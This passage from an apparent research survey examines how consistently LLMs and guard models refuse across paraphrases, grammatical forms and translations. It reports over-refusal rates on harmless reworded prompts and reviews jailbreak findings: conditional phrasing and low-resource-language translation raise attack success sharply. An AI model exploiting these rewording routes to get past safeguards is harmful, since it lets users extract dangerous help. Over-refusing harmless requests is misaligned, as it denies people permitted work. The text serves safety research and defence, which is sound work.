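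Mistakes by the judge are harder to rule out. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of safe responses as unsafe, independently for each form, the four new forms would add almost 4 percentage points of false failures. Claude's verdicts on unsafe content agreed closely with a human's in a sample of 185 responses, but differed from GPT-4o's on 4.8% of another 250. Such errors could account for much of the 5.4-point increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but less of the 13.0-point increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

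The five forms are also weaker evidence about rewording in general than their number might suggest. Zhou and colleagues caution that three of the four new forms came from the same translation tools and may share those tools' quirks. The fourth, indirect framing, did not use them, and by itself it added between 1.1 and 4.6 percentage points of new failures in the three models for which they report it, so shared tools do not explain the whole effect. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

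### Commands, questions and statements

Changes of grammar had a much larger effect in open models. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, all originally commands, in seven other grammatical forms, including present, past and future questions, a passive question and a conditional. They tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts produced a harmful response. The conditional was the most effective form in every model, raising the attack success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over commands.

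Part of the gap between this result and Zhou and colleagues' small average effects comes from the ten attempts. Klerings and colleagues separately studied Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, and found that the largest rise was 60 percentage points with ten attempts but 24 with a single, non-random response. The models and rewriting methods also differ, so the two studies do not show which factor matters most.

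Grammar also affected how often the model refused harmless prompts. Gemma-2 2B refused all the harmful commands and 25% of the harmless look-alikes phrased as commands. The corresponding rates were 98% and 30% for statements, and 76% and 8% for conditionals. The conditional form seems to have made the model less likely to refuse in general, rather than specifically worse at detecting harm.

Training data is a plausible cause. Klerings and colleagues classified the final sentence of each English prompt in three public training collections as a command or a question. Commands made up 87% of Olmo 3's SFT data. To test whether this imbalance matters, they fine-tuned copies of a Llama base model on safety examples in different forms. The table gives attack success rates over ten attempts.

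| Test form | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |

Training on safety examples phrased as commands barely helped with conditionals, while training on mixed forms almost closed the gap. However, mixed training raised the failure rate on commands from 0% to 23%, which Klerings and colleagues attribute partly to the smaller number of safety examples in that form. The test also favoured mixed training, because the same model, given the same instructions, wrote both the training and the test rewrites. General ability changed little in the published comparison, which doesn't report an over-refusal rate for the retrained models.

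*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) found a similar pattern in 108 matched sets of prompts. An open language model refused 29.6% of statements but only 8.3% of the same statements turned into questions. Some of that drop may be appropriate, because a question does not endorse a claim as a statement does. But adding an affirmation after the question, which restores the endorsement, raised refusals only to 19.4%.

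### Harmless paraphrases

Zhou and colleagues repeated their procedure with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Between 6% and 18% of these were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one other form. This is similar to the rate of new failures on harmful requests, but the two sets of prompts cover different subjects, so the rates are not closely comparable. Some of the refusals may also come from bad translations, because safe prompts that sound dangerous can depend on a double meaning, such as "killing" a computer program, that translation may lose.

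Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied harmless prompts on a larger scale. They took 2,000 seed prompts from over-refusal tests and rewrote each one five times, changing the vocabulary, the formality or how dangerous the keywords sounded. The resulting collection, ParaGuard, contains about 10,000 prompts. They then looked for cases in which a model refused one prompt but accepted similar ones.

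For each rejected prompt r, their method finds the five most similar accepted prompts by embedding. These neighbours can come from anywhere in the collection, so they need not be paraphrases of r. For each neighbour a, it then calculates a confusion score:

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift is the average distance between the embeddings of words, or parts of words, in the same position in the two prompts. Probability shift is the average difference in how likely the model found them. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how predictable the model found each prompt as a whole, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average score over the five neighbours is CI(r), and three measures summarise these averages over all rejected prompts:

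- **Confusion index:** the mean of CI(r).
- **Confusion rate:** the share of rejected prompts with CI(r) of at least 0.75.
- **Confusion depth:** the standard deviation of CI(r).

Suppose a rejected prompt has two neighbours. The first has a drift of 0.8, a probability shift of 0.5 and a perplexity contrast of 0.9, so its confusion score is 0.32 + 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.82. If the second neighbour scores 0.72, the prompt's CI(r) is 0.77. If the only other rejected prompt has a CI(r) of 0.67, the confusion index is 0.72, the confusion rate is 50% and the confusion depth is 0.05.

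| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion index | Confusion rate | Confusion depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
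| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in consistency.

The measures do not support this conclusion well. All three parts of the confusion score increase as the prompts become less alike, so a model that rejected one prompt and accepted an almost identical one would score close to zero, even though this is the clearest kind of inconsistency. The threshold of 0.75 also magnifies small differences. It is almost exactly Llama 2 13B's average (0.749) but more than two standard deviations above Qwen 3 8B's (0.670), so their rates are 50.1% and 0.4%.

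A direct count of the seeds whose paraphrases received different verdicts would be easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues counted the harmful requests that each model refused in some forms but not in others. The share ranged from 15–18% for the two GPT models to 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The label flip rate is a similar measure for guard models.

### Checking that a rewrite preserves intent

A rewrite that changes the meaning of a request can hide a model's failures or create false ones, depending on how the study scores responses. Zhou and colleagues gave the judge the original harmful request for reference. A response to a softened version is unlikely to help with the original, so faulty rewrites should mostly make the models look safer than they are.

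They also had Claude compare each rewrite with its original. It rated the intent as preserved in 94.1% of the mixed-language versions, 93.8% of the translations and 91.9% of the paraphrases, but only 82.4% of the indirect framings. DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate fell from 18.9% on the original requests to 6.8% on the indirect framings. Even if none of the rewrites that lost the intent drew an unsafe response, the rate on the rest would be about 8.3% (6.8/0.824), so lost intent explains only a small part of the fall.

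Excluding the rewrites that failed the check also changed the overall results little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that were unsafe in any form fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. The check is limited because Claude judged both the rewrites and the responses, so a blind spot about one kind of harm could affect both sets of judgments.

Addepalli and colleagues gave their judge the new question instead of the seed and told it to mark a response as safe if the question was harmless. This guards against counting answers to harmless questions as failures. But a question can be harmful in a different or milder way than its seed, and a harmful response to it still counted as a failure for that seed. With about 1,000 questions per seed, even if only 1% differed in this way, each seed would have around ten such questions.

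Klerings and colleagues relied on instructing the rewriting model to preserve meaning, and their manual checks covered grammar and form. They have some indirect evidence that the harm remained. A simple classifier trained on models' internal states separated harmful commands from harmless ones with about 70% accuracy, and was about as accurate on the other grammatical forms. If rewriting had removed much of the harm, accuracy should have fallen. But guessing would achieve 50%, so the classifier may be too crude to detect subtle changes.

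When a study counts refusals of supposedly harmless prompts as failures, a correct refusal can be recorded as a failure if rewriting has made the prompt harmful. ParaGuard accepted a rewrite if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the seed prompt's and its wording was not too close to the seed's. Three automatic classifiers also had to give it a combined risk score between 0.30 and 0.70. That range excludes prompts that look clearly safe as well as those that look clearly dangerous, and Anonto and colleagues report no human check of what remained. Mistral 7B refused only 4.7% of the prompts, so if rewriting had made 5% of them harmful, all of its refusals could have been correct.

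Human raters could judge separately whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the harmfulness of the original, as Broomfield and colleagues' definition requires. The experts in Neuwinger and colleagues' study did something similar for the harm labels. Splitting a message over several turns needs much less checking because the words stay the same, but it is less like the way people usually reword a request.

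## Whether refusals survive translation

Translation changes the words of a request but keeps its meaning nearly the same. Refusals usually carry over between widely used languages, as they mostly did in Zhou and colleagues' Chinese translations, but often fail in languages with little text online. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

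The drop in refusals is not limited to Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B in three more languages. The model did not refuse 4.9% of the prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These rates include confused or useless responses, so they overstate the harm. In Belarusian, for example, the attack success rate was about 16%.

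### Training in one language or twelve

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tests whether refusal training in English is enough. It introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful questions with paired responses in 12 European languages. A language model wrote the questions directly in each language, following instructions that named a type of crime, a specific activity and a writing style. The questions therefore match in subject and style but are not translations of one another, so some gaps in results between languages may reflect differences in the questions.

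Krasnodębska and colleagues kept a question only if two guard models labelled it unsafe. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote a refusal, and a copy of the model with refusals disabled wrote a harmful answer. Both guards had to label the refusal safe, and at least one had to label the answer unsafe. A researcher checked 100 examples per language after machine translation into English. All 1,200 refusals were valid and at least 98% of the questions in each language were dangerous, but the share of answers that were dangerous ranged from 57% in German to 96% in Polish.

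Training used DPO, with the refusal as the preferred response and changes in probability measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The starting models were 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama whose refusals other developers had disabled. English-only training used 2,889 pairs, and balanced training 2,889 in each language, or 34,668 in total. The table gives attack success rates on 1,400 new questions per language.

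| Language | 8B before | 8B English-only | 8B balanced | 70B before | 70B English-only | 70B balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| German | 26.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 49.8% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Italian | 64.3% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 66.7% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| French | 49.7% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 73.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
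| Portuguese | 70.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Polish | 79.0% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 88.9% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Czech | 58.8% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 70.1% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 9.2% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Lithuanian | 41.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 50.4% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 8.9% | 57.3% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Average | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

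Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training doesn't ensure safety in other languages. The 70B results support this, especially in Slovak and Slovenian. But balanced training used twelve times as many pairs, so the extra data may have helped as much as the extra languages. On the 8B model, English-only training did better, with a lower average than balanced training, although they describe balanced training as the best option for both models.

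Eleven more runs each trained the 8B model on 2,889 pairs in one other language, so the amount of data no longer differed. After training on Latvian, attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time in Latvian and 35.0% of the time in English. English examples protected the model better in Latvian than Latvian examples did.

After English-only training, the 8B model replied in Slovak to only 23% of the Slovak questions, down from 74% before training. This makes its results less impressive, because a refusal in the wrong language counts as safe even though the user may not understand it. The 70B model nearly always replied in the user's language, so its results are a cleaner test of transfer.

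The disabled refusals may also have been easy to restore, as in *Safety at One Shot*. But restoration cannot fully explain the 8B model's result. Its attack success rate in Slovenian was 2.1% after English-only training, compared with 33.7% for Meta's released version, which had its refusals intact. The 70B model's rate in Slovenian was 19.8% after English-only training, still above the released version's 7.4%.

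Training hardly changed the models' general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU test, the 8B model averaged 52.4% across 11 languages before training, 52.4% after English-only training and 52.0% after balanced training. The 70B model averaged 73.0%, 72.9% and 72.7%. Neither Global MMLU, which is multiple-choice, nor RefusEU, which contains only harmful questions, would show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests.

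In a small test of harmless writing tasks, such as rephrasing a text, the 8B model's average correctness score in the six lower-resource languages fell from 2.05 out of 5 to 1.14 with English-only training and to 1.71 with balanced training. An automated judge assigned the scores, and refusals, replies in the wrong language and worse writing could each lower them.

### Making translations agree

RefusEU training treats every question separately. Consistency methods instead pair a prompt x with its translation x′, and recent ones differ in what they compare:

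- **Responses:** *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) penalises differences between the response probabilities for x and x′, with a second penalty for drifting from the original model. It aims at consistent answers in general, not specifically at refusals.
- **Preferences:** *MPO* (2025) compares how strongly the model favours a safe response over an unsafe one. The gap in the model's dominant language serves as the target for the other languages.
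- **Representations:** a loss by Bu and colleagues makes the internal vectors for translated prompts point in similar directions. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), it needs no example responses in the target languages.

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a less direct, three-step method and reports detailed results on languages absent from safety training.

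The first step finds the layer at which the model's internal states depend most on meaning and least on language. Yang and colleagues group the states once by request, with all translations of a request together, and once by language. They then choose the layer

L* = argmax over l of [S_meaning(l) − S_language(l)]

where S is the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own group and far from other groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is layer 14 of 32.

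The second step trains a small classifier on the state h at that layer. It outputs a number z, and training minimises

L_classifier = −[s log σ(z) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(z))]

where s is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a probability.

The third step trains the language model to use z when it responds:

L_response = E[ω · σ(β(log(P(y | x, z) / P_ref(y | x, z)) − c))]

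Here y is an example response, P is the model's probability for it, P_ref is its probability under a frozen reference model, β is a scaling factor and c is a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall. For minimisation to work as intended, the weight ω must be negative when y is desirable and positive when it is undesirable.

The consistency comes from the classifier's input; no term compares x with x′. If z changes by at most K per unit of distance between states, then |z − z′| ≤ K‖h − h′‖, so translations with nearly the same state receive nearly the same signal. The same bound applies to a harmless prompt whose state is close to that of a harmful one.

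Yang and colleagues trained only on English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows attack success rates for two sets of harmful prompts translated into two languages not used in training. ORPO is another form of preference training.

| Model and method | MultiJail, Swahili | MultiJail, Bengali | HarmBench, Swahili | HarmBench, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 46% | 39% | 58% | 65% |
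| with DPO | 19% | 15% | 29% | 24% |
| with ORPO | 28% | 13% | 23% | 15% |
| with MPO | 28% | 14% | 31% | 19% |
| with LASA | 8% | 5% | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 56% | 27% | 86% | 52% |
| with DPO | 47% | 15% | 70% | 33% |
| with ORPO | 45% | 12% | 56% | 14% |
| with MPO | 46% | 16% | 72% | 32% |
| with LASA | 13% | 5% | 25% | 16% |

LASA's advantage is large in Swahili, but ORPO did slightly better in Bengali on HarmBench. MPO, the only explicit consistency loss in the comparison, was no better overall than ordinary preference training. This is weak evidence against MPO, because a rival method's developers ran the test and MPO may need the target languages in its training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) does claim transfer to unseen low-resource languages, without example responses in those languages.

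The choice of layer seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues attached the classifier to Llama's final layer, the average attack success rate was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% at the layer they chose. LASA did worse than ORPO on emoji prompts whose meaning the model had to work out (11% against 4%), so LASA may depend on the harm being fairly explicit.

There is much less evidence on harmless prompts. Yang and colleagues report that LASA preserved scores on tests of knowledge, conversation and mathematics, but such tests rarely contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The results therefore show that LASA improves refusal of harmful prompts in unseen languages, but not yet that it does so while still answering harmless prompts that resemble them. The case for an explicit consistency loss is weaker still.

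### Why refusals fail to transfer

A model that refuses a request may comply with its translation for two main reasons. The model may represent the translated request so differently that little information about the harm remains, or the information may still be present but not trigger a refusal.

Wang and colleagues found some support for the first explanation in their study of translated prompts. For each language, they subtracted the model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. The resulting "refusal directions" were nearly parallel across languages, and adding the English direction to the model's states made it refuse more in other languages. But the states for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more outside English. In Llama-3.1-8B, the silhouette score, which measures how well the two groups separate, was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

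That overlap doesn't explain the failures very well. The score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German, although the model complied far more often in Yoruba. Ivanova's results fit that explanation better. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and to below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir, the three languages with the highest compliance. Only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also finds only weak links between prompts in such languages and the English representation of harm, but describes its evidence as correlational.

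The best evidence for the second explanation comes from Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction v from ten high-resource languages and gave each prompt the score

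s(x) = h(x) · v

In most of the low-resource languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, but the harmful prompts' scores were lower than in high-resource languages. Suppose harmful prompts score about 10 in English and harmless ones about 2, and refusal begins at 6. If the scores in Khmer are 5 and 1, they still separate the two kinds of prompt, but the model refuses neither.

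To correct this shift, Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on internal states, mostly from high-resource languages, and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. They added v to the model's state when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. In the low-resource languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Without target-language examples, the rates were 54.5% and 10.1%, but Llama became worse at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

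The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had labelled correctly but that the model still answered after the correction.

In all the studies that use these prompts, the harmful ones come from attack benchmarks and the harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions, so a direction that separates them may partly reflect subject or style. On two other safety sets, Gemma's classifier had a balanced accuracy of at least 90%. Before calibration, Llama's reached only 56% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

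The two explanations can both be true, since a lower score is a difference in representation. The second seems to explain many failures in languages that a model understands reasonably well. The first is more plausible for languages it barely knows. Yang and colleagues found that their classifier recognised harmful Swahili prompts more accurately in models that scored higher on a Swahili knowledge test. If a model never extracted the information needed to recognise harm, calibrating a threshold cannot recover it.

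### When translations deserve different responses

Transferring refusals from a dominant language assumes that the same requests are harmful everywhere. *MPO* makes this assumption openly, calling safety guidelines universal, and leaves differences in cultural values to future work. The assumption is reasonable for requests for bomb-making instructions but not for every request, since, as Ivanova notes, what a model should refuse can vary with culture, law and language.

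Distilling spirits at home for personal use is legal in New Zealand but illegal without authorisation in Britain and Poland. A request for instructions in Polish is more likely than one in English to come from someone who lives where this is an offence. But the English request could come from Auckland or London, so the model needs the user's location as well as the language. A consistency penalty on the two versions would push the model towards the same response wherever the user lives.

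A word can also be more offensive in one language or region than in another. The Spanish verb *coger* means "to take" in Spain but is a vulgar word for sex in much of Latin America. A translator can turn an innocent sentence into an offensive one, or soften an insult until it no longer warrants a refusal. A consistency loss should give such pairs a weight of zero. Finding them takes people who know both languages and the places where they are spoken. The RefusEU check relied on machine translations into English, so it could easily miss them.

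## Training guard models to score paraphrases alike

Consistency training is simpler to test on guard models than on chat models, because a guard's output is a single score. Pinneri and Louizos trained six open guards to give similar scores to different wordings of the same response. They paraphrased responses, not user prompts, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about whether a chat model refuses a reworded request. By their main measure, the guards' verdicts became much more consistent, and accuracy usually rose slightly. But two simpler versions of the method achieved consistency by pushing scores towards "safe", and part of the recommended version's gain in accuracy seems to come from shifting scores towards "unsafe".

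### From paraphrases to a shared target

Each guard gives a response a score p from 0 (certainly unsafe) to 1 (certainly safe), and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. Wording can change the verdict even for refusals. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41.

The method has five steps:

1. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, responds to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset built for detecting hate speech, and rewords each response several times.
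2. The same model discards the rewordings that it judges to have changed the meaning.
3. The guard scores the remaining versions of each response. Pinneri and Louizos choose which sets to train on partly by how much the scores vary.
4. A fixed rule turns the scores in each set into one target, p̂.
5. Training moves every score in the set towards the target by minimising

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

where n is the number of versions and pᵢ is the score of version i.

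This loss resembles the second term of the general objective, but it compares each paraphrase's score with a shared target instead of comparing paraphrases in pairs. It has no counterpart to L_refusal because the method uses no safety labels. The shared verdict therefore depends entirely on the guard's existing scores and the rule for choosing p̂.

Pinneri and Louizos compared three rules. Two simply take the mean or the median of the scores. The third, which they call skew-aware, converts each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and computes Bowley's skewness:

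B = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂)/(Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the sorted log-odds. A positive B means a few versions score much safer than the rest, and the target is the 25th percentile. If B is negative, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile. Two made-up sets of five scores show how the rules differ.

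| Scores | Mean | Median | Skew-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the first set, three of the five versions count as unsafe, but two high scores bring the mean above 0.5. Training on the mean would push all five towards a "safe" verdict. The skewness is about 0.6, so the skew-aware rule sets the target to 0.30, which preserves the majority verdict of "unsafe".

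The second set is the mirror image of the first. Here the skew-aware rule chooses the safest of the three targets, although Pinneri and Louizos describe it as conservative. That is sensible if the two low scores are mistakes. But if the response is harmful and only two of its wordings make the harm obvious to the guard, training teaches the guard to miss it in all five. (A chat model poses a further problem, since its target has to be a whole response instead of a number.)

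### Flip rates and accuracy

Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses into three bins by score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 and above). Before training, at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict of Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, for 50% of the confidently unsafe responses, 83.33% of the ambiguous ones and 0.25% of the confidently safe ones.

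The table shows the results of training with the skew-aware target. The average flip rate weights the three bins equally, although the safe bin is far larger than the others. The next two columns split the original responses at 0.5 instead. BeaverTails is a set of responses that human annotators labelled for safety.

| Guard | Average flip rate | Flip rate, scores below 0.5 | Flip rate, scores of 0.5 or more | BeaverTails accuracy |
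|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.53% → 24.66% | 59.09% → 50.00% | 0.54% → 1.59% | 72.49% → 74.54% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.91% → 18.18% | 79.49% → 36.78% | 1.29% → 2.90% | 68.72% → 72.03% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.87% → 9.14% | 79.66% → 65.35% | 1.48% → 2.33% | 80.77% → 82.89% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.36% → 15.21% | 67.44% → 46.84% | 4.28% → 3.63% | 79.94% → 79.81% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.82% → 15.65% | 59.38% → 35.71% | 1.09% → 1.78% | 47.73% → 49.06% |
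| ShieldGemma 2B | 34.99% → 6.54% | 63.64% → 33.80% | 0.84% → 3.56% | 47.96% → 49.12% |

Across the six guards, the average flip rate fell by about 58%. Accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points on average (the 2.5% that Pinneri and Louizos report is a relative change). For the three larger guards, the average flip rates after training don't match the rates for the separate bins. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B's average is given as 24.66%, but its bins give 27.8%, which is still well below the starting rate.

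The results are less favourable when split at 0.5. Verdicts became steadier in all six guards for responses scored as unsafe, but less steady in five of them for responses scored as safe.

### Consistency through a uniform wrong verdict

The mean target produced even lower flip rates. Among ambiguous responses, the average rate was 13.78% for the three larger guards and 3.17% for the three smaller ones, compared with 28.72% and 31.65% for the skew-aware target. But accuracy on BeaverTails fell by a relative 0.71% and 1.29%. Pinneri and Louizos found that training on the mean pushed scores upwards, in some cases so far that no score remained in the confidently unsafe bin. The median target also reduced accuracy.

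The loss doesn't prevent a guard from giving every response the same score. If that score is 0.9, the mean, the median and every percentile of each set are also 0.9, so the loss is zero under all three rules even though the guard lets every harmful response through. The choice of target affects which way training moves the scores, but a target computed only from the guard's own scores can't prevent this.

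The skew-aware target seems to move verdicts towards "unsafe". The published accuracy and F1 scores make it possible to estimate by how much. F1 combines two kinds of error: labelling harmful responses safe and labelling safe responses unsafe. Let A be the accuracy, F the F1 score for the "safe" label, and t the share of all responses that the guard correctly labels safe. Then

F = 2t/(2t + 1 − A), so t = F(1 − A)/(2(1 − F))

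and A − t is the share that it correctly labels unsafe. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, count 1,733 harmful responses among the 3,021 in a BeaverTails test split, or 57.4%. If Pinneri and Louizos used the same split, Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 55% of the harmful responses before training and 61% afterwards. The share of safe responses that it labelled safe fell from about 96% to 93%. The same calculation shows the other five guards moving in the same direction.

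Accuracy therefore rose largely because guards that had been missing many harmful responses became stricter. Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gain shows a change in what the guards have learned, since redistributing probabilities cannot change a verdict. The recalibration method they tested cannot change verdicts, but requiring a score above, say, 0.7 for a "safe" verdict would change many of them without any training. Comparing the trained guards with untrained ones at a better threshold would show how much training on paraphrases contributed. Labelling every response unsafe would be 57.4% accurate, which is better than either ShieldGemma model managed before or after training.

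In one published example, Llama Guard 3 8B originally scored a sexist remark about women and computer science at 0.94 and a slang version of it at 0.90. After training, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.40, which changed both verdicts from safe to unsafe but left the gap between the two wordings at 0.04.

The shift also makes the flip rates harder to compare, because training changes which responses fall below 0.5. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the rate of 79.49% before training equals 31/39, and the rate of 36.78% afterwards equals 32/87. If these are the actual counts, the number of unsafe-scoring responses with a flip hardly changed, and the rate fell because the guard scored more than twice as many responses as unsafe. The rate more than doubled among responses scored as safe, a much larger group, so flips may have become more common overall.

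### Styles absent from training

Pinneri and Louizos also paraphrased responses in four styles they had left out of training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate talk. The table gives the flip rates by bin.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.33% → 37.04% | 84.21% → 74.58% | 6.47% → 10.04% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.85% → 27.27% | 91.30% → 82.26% | 13.26% → 17.04% |
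| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.00% → 16.67% | 68.94% → 72.03% | 18.90% → 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.27% → 16.67% | 88.08% → 78.39% | 49.44% → 30.29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31% → 18.18% | 84.44% → 55.96% | 9.69% → 3.97% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55% → 25.00% | 90.70% → 56.34% | 11.52% → 10.18% |

For confidently unsafe responses, consistency carried over to the new styles in every guard. For confidently safe responses, flips became rarer in three guards and more common in the other three, including both Llama Guards. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalise. That holds for the ShieldGemma models and the small Granite Guardian, whose flip rates fell in all three bins, but less well for the others. Llama Guard probably became more likely to block a harmless answer because of its style, for example because it sounds like a pirate.

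Some flips may be correct because the paraphrase changed the meaning. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in." at 0.21 and its supposed paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access." at 0.90. The first could be a hostile remark about migrants, while the second sounds like advice on locking a server room. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so the guard labelled both unsafe.

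The model that filtered the paraphrases may have been less reliable than its reported precision of over 90% suggests. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, it reached that level only when Pinneri and Louizos used a looser standard of similarity than the one they adopted, or when they kept only the pairs it accepted most confidently, which left out more than 90% of the good pairs. At their adopted standard and without a confidence cut-off, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough. Its precision on real paraphrases could still be much higher, because three quarters of the benchmark's pairs were not close matches. The filter accepted about 57% of the good pairs and 10% of the bad ones, so if 90% of the generated paraphrases preserve the meaning, about 98% of those it accepts should too. But this assumes that bad paraphrases are as easy to spot as unrelated sentences, and subtle changes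 of meaning are probably harder.

### Calibration

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos report that consistency training also improved calibration. The error fell from 0.256 to 0.183 for Llama Guard 3 8B and by smaller proportions for the ShieldGemma models. But it rose from 0.047 to 0.089 for the 2B Granite Guardian and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the 8B version, the two guards that were already well calibrated.

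They also claim the reverse, that better calibration makes verdicts more consistent. Their evidence comes from temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a constant T. With T = 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43, which moves the response from the confidently unsafe bin to the ambiguous one but leaves the verdict as "unsafe". Temperature scaling reduced the average flip rate across the untrained guards from 36.08% to 21.11% without changing any verdicts, as Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge in an appendix. The drop comes entirely from responses moving between bins, which is another reason to prefer the flip rates calculated by splitting scores at 0.5.

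Guards can be better calibrated without consistency training. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard with an objective based on reconstructing hidden parts of a text. The guard's calibration error was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard from Alibaba.

### Applying the idea to prompts

Pham, Vu and colleagues come closest to extending this kind of training to prompts. In *UniGuard* (2026), they took 1,000 labelled safety cases and wrote each in several formats, or "views": a user prompt, a response, a long conversation, a record of one AI agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned a guard with 0.6 billion parameters on the sum of three losses:

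- **Classification loss:** penalises a wrong verdict on any view.
- **Contrastive loss:** brings the internal vectors for two views together if they come from the same case and have the same label, and pushes other pairs apart.
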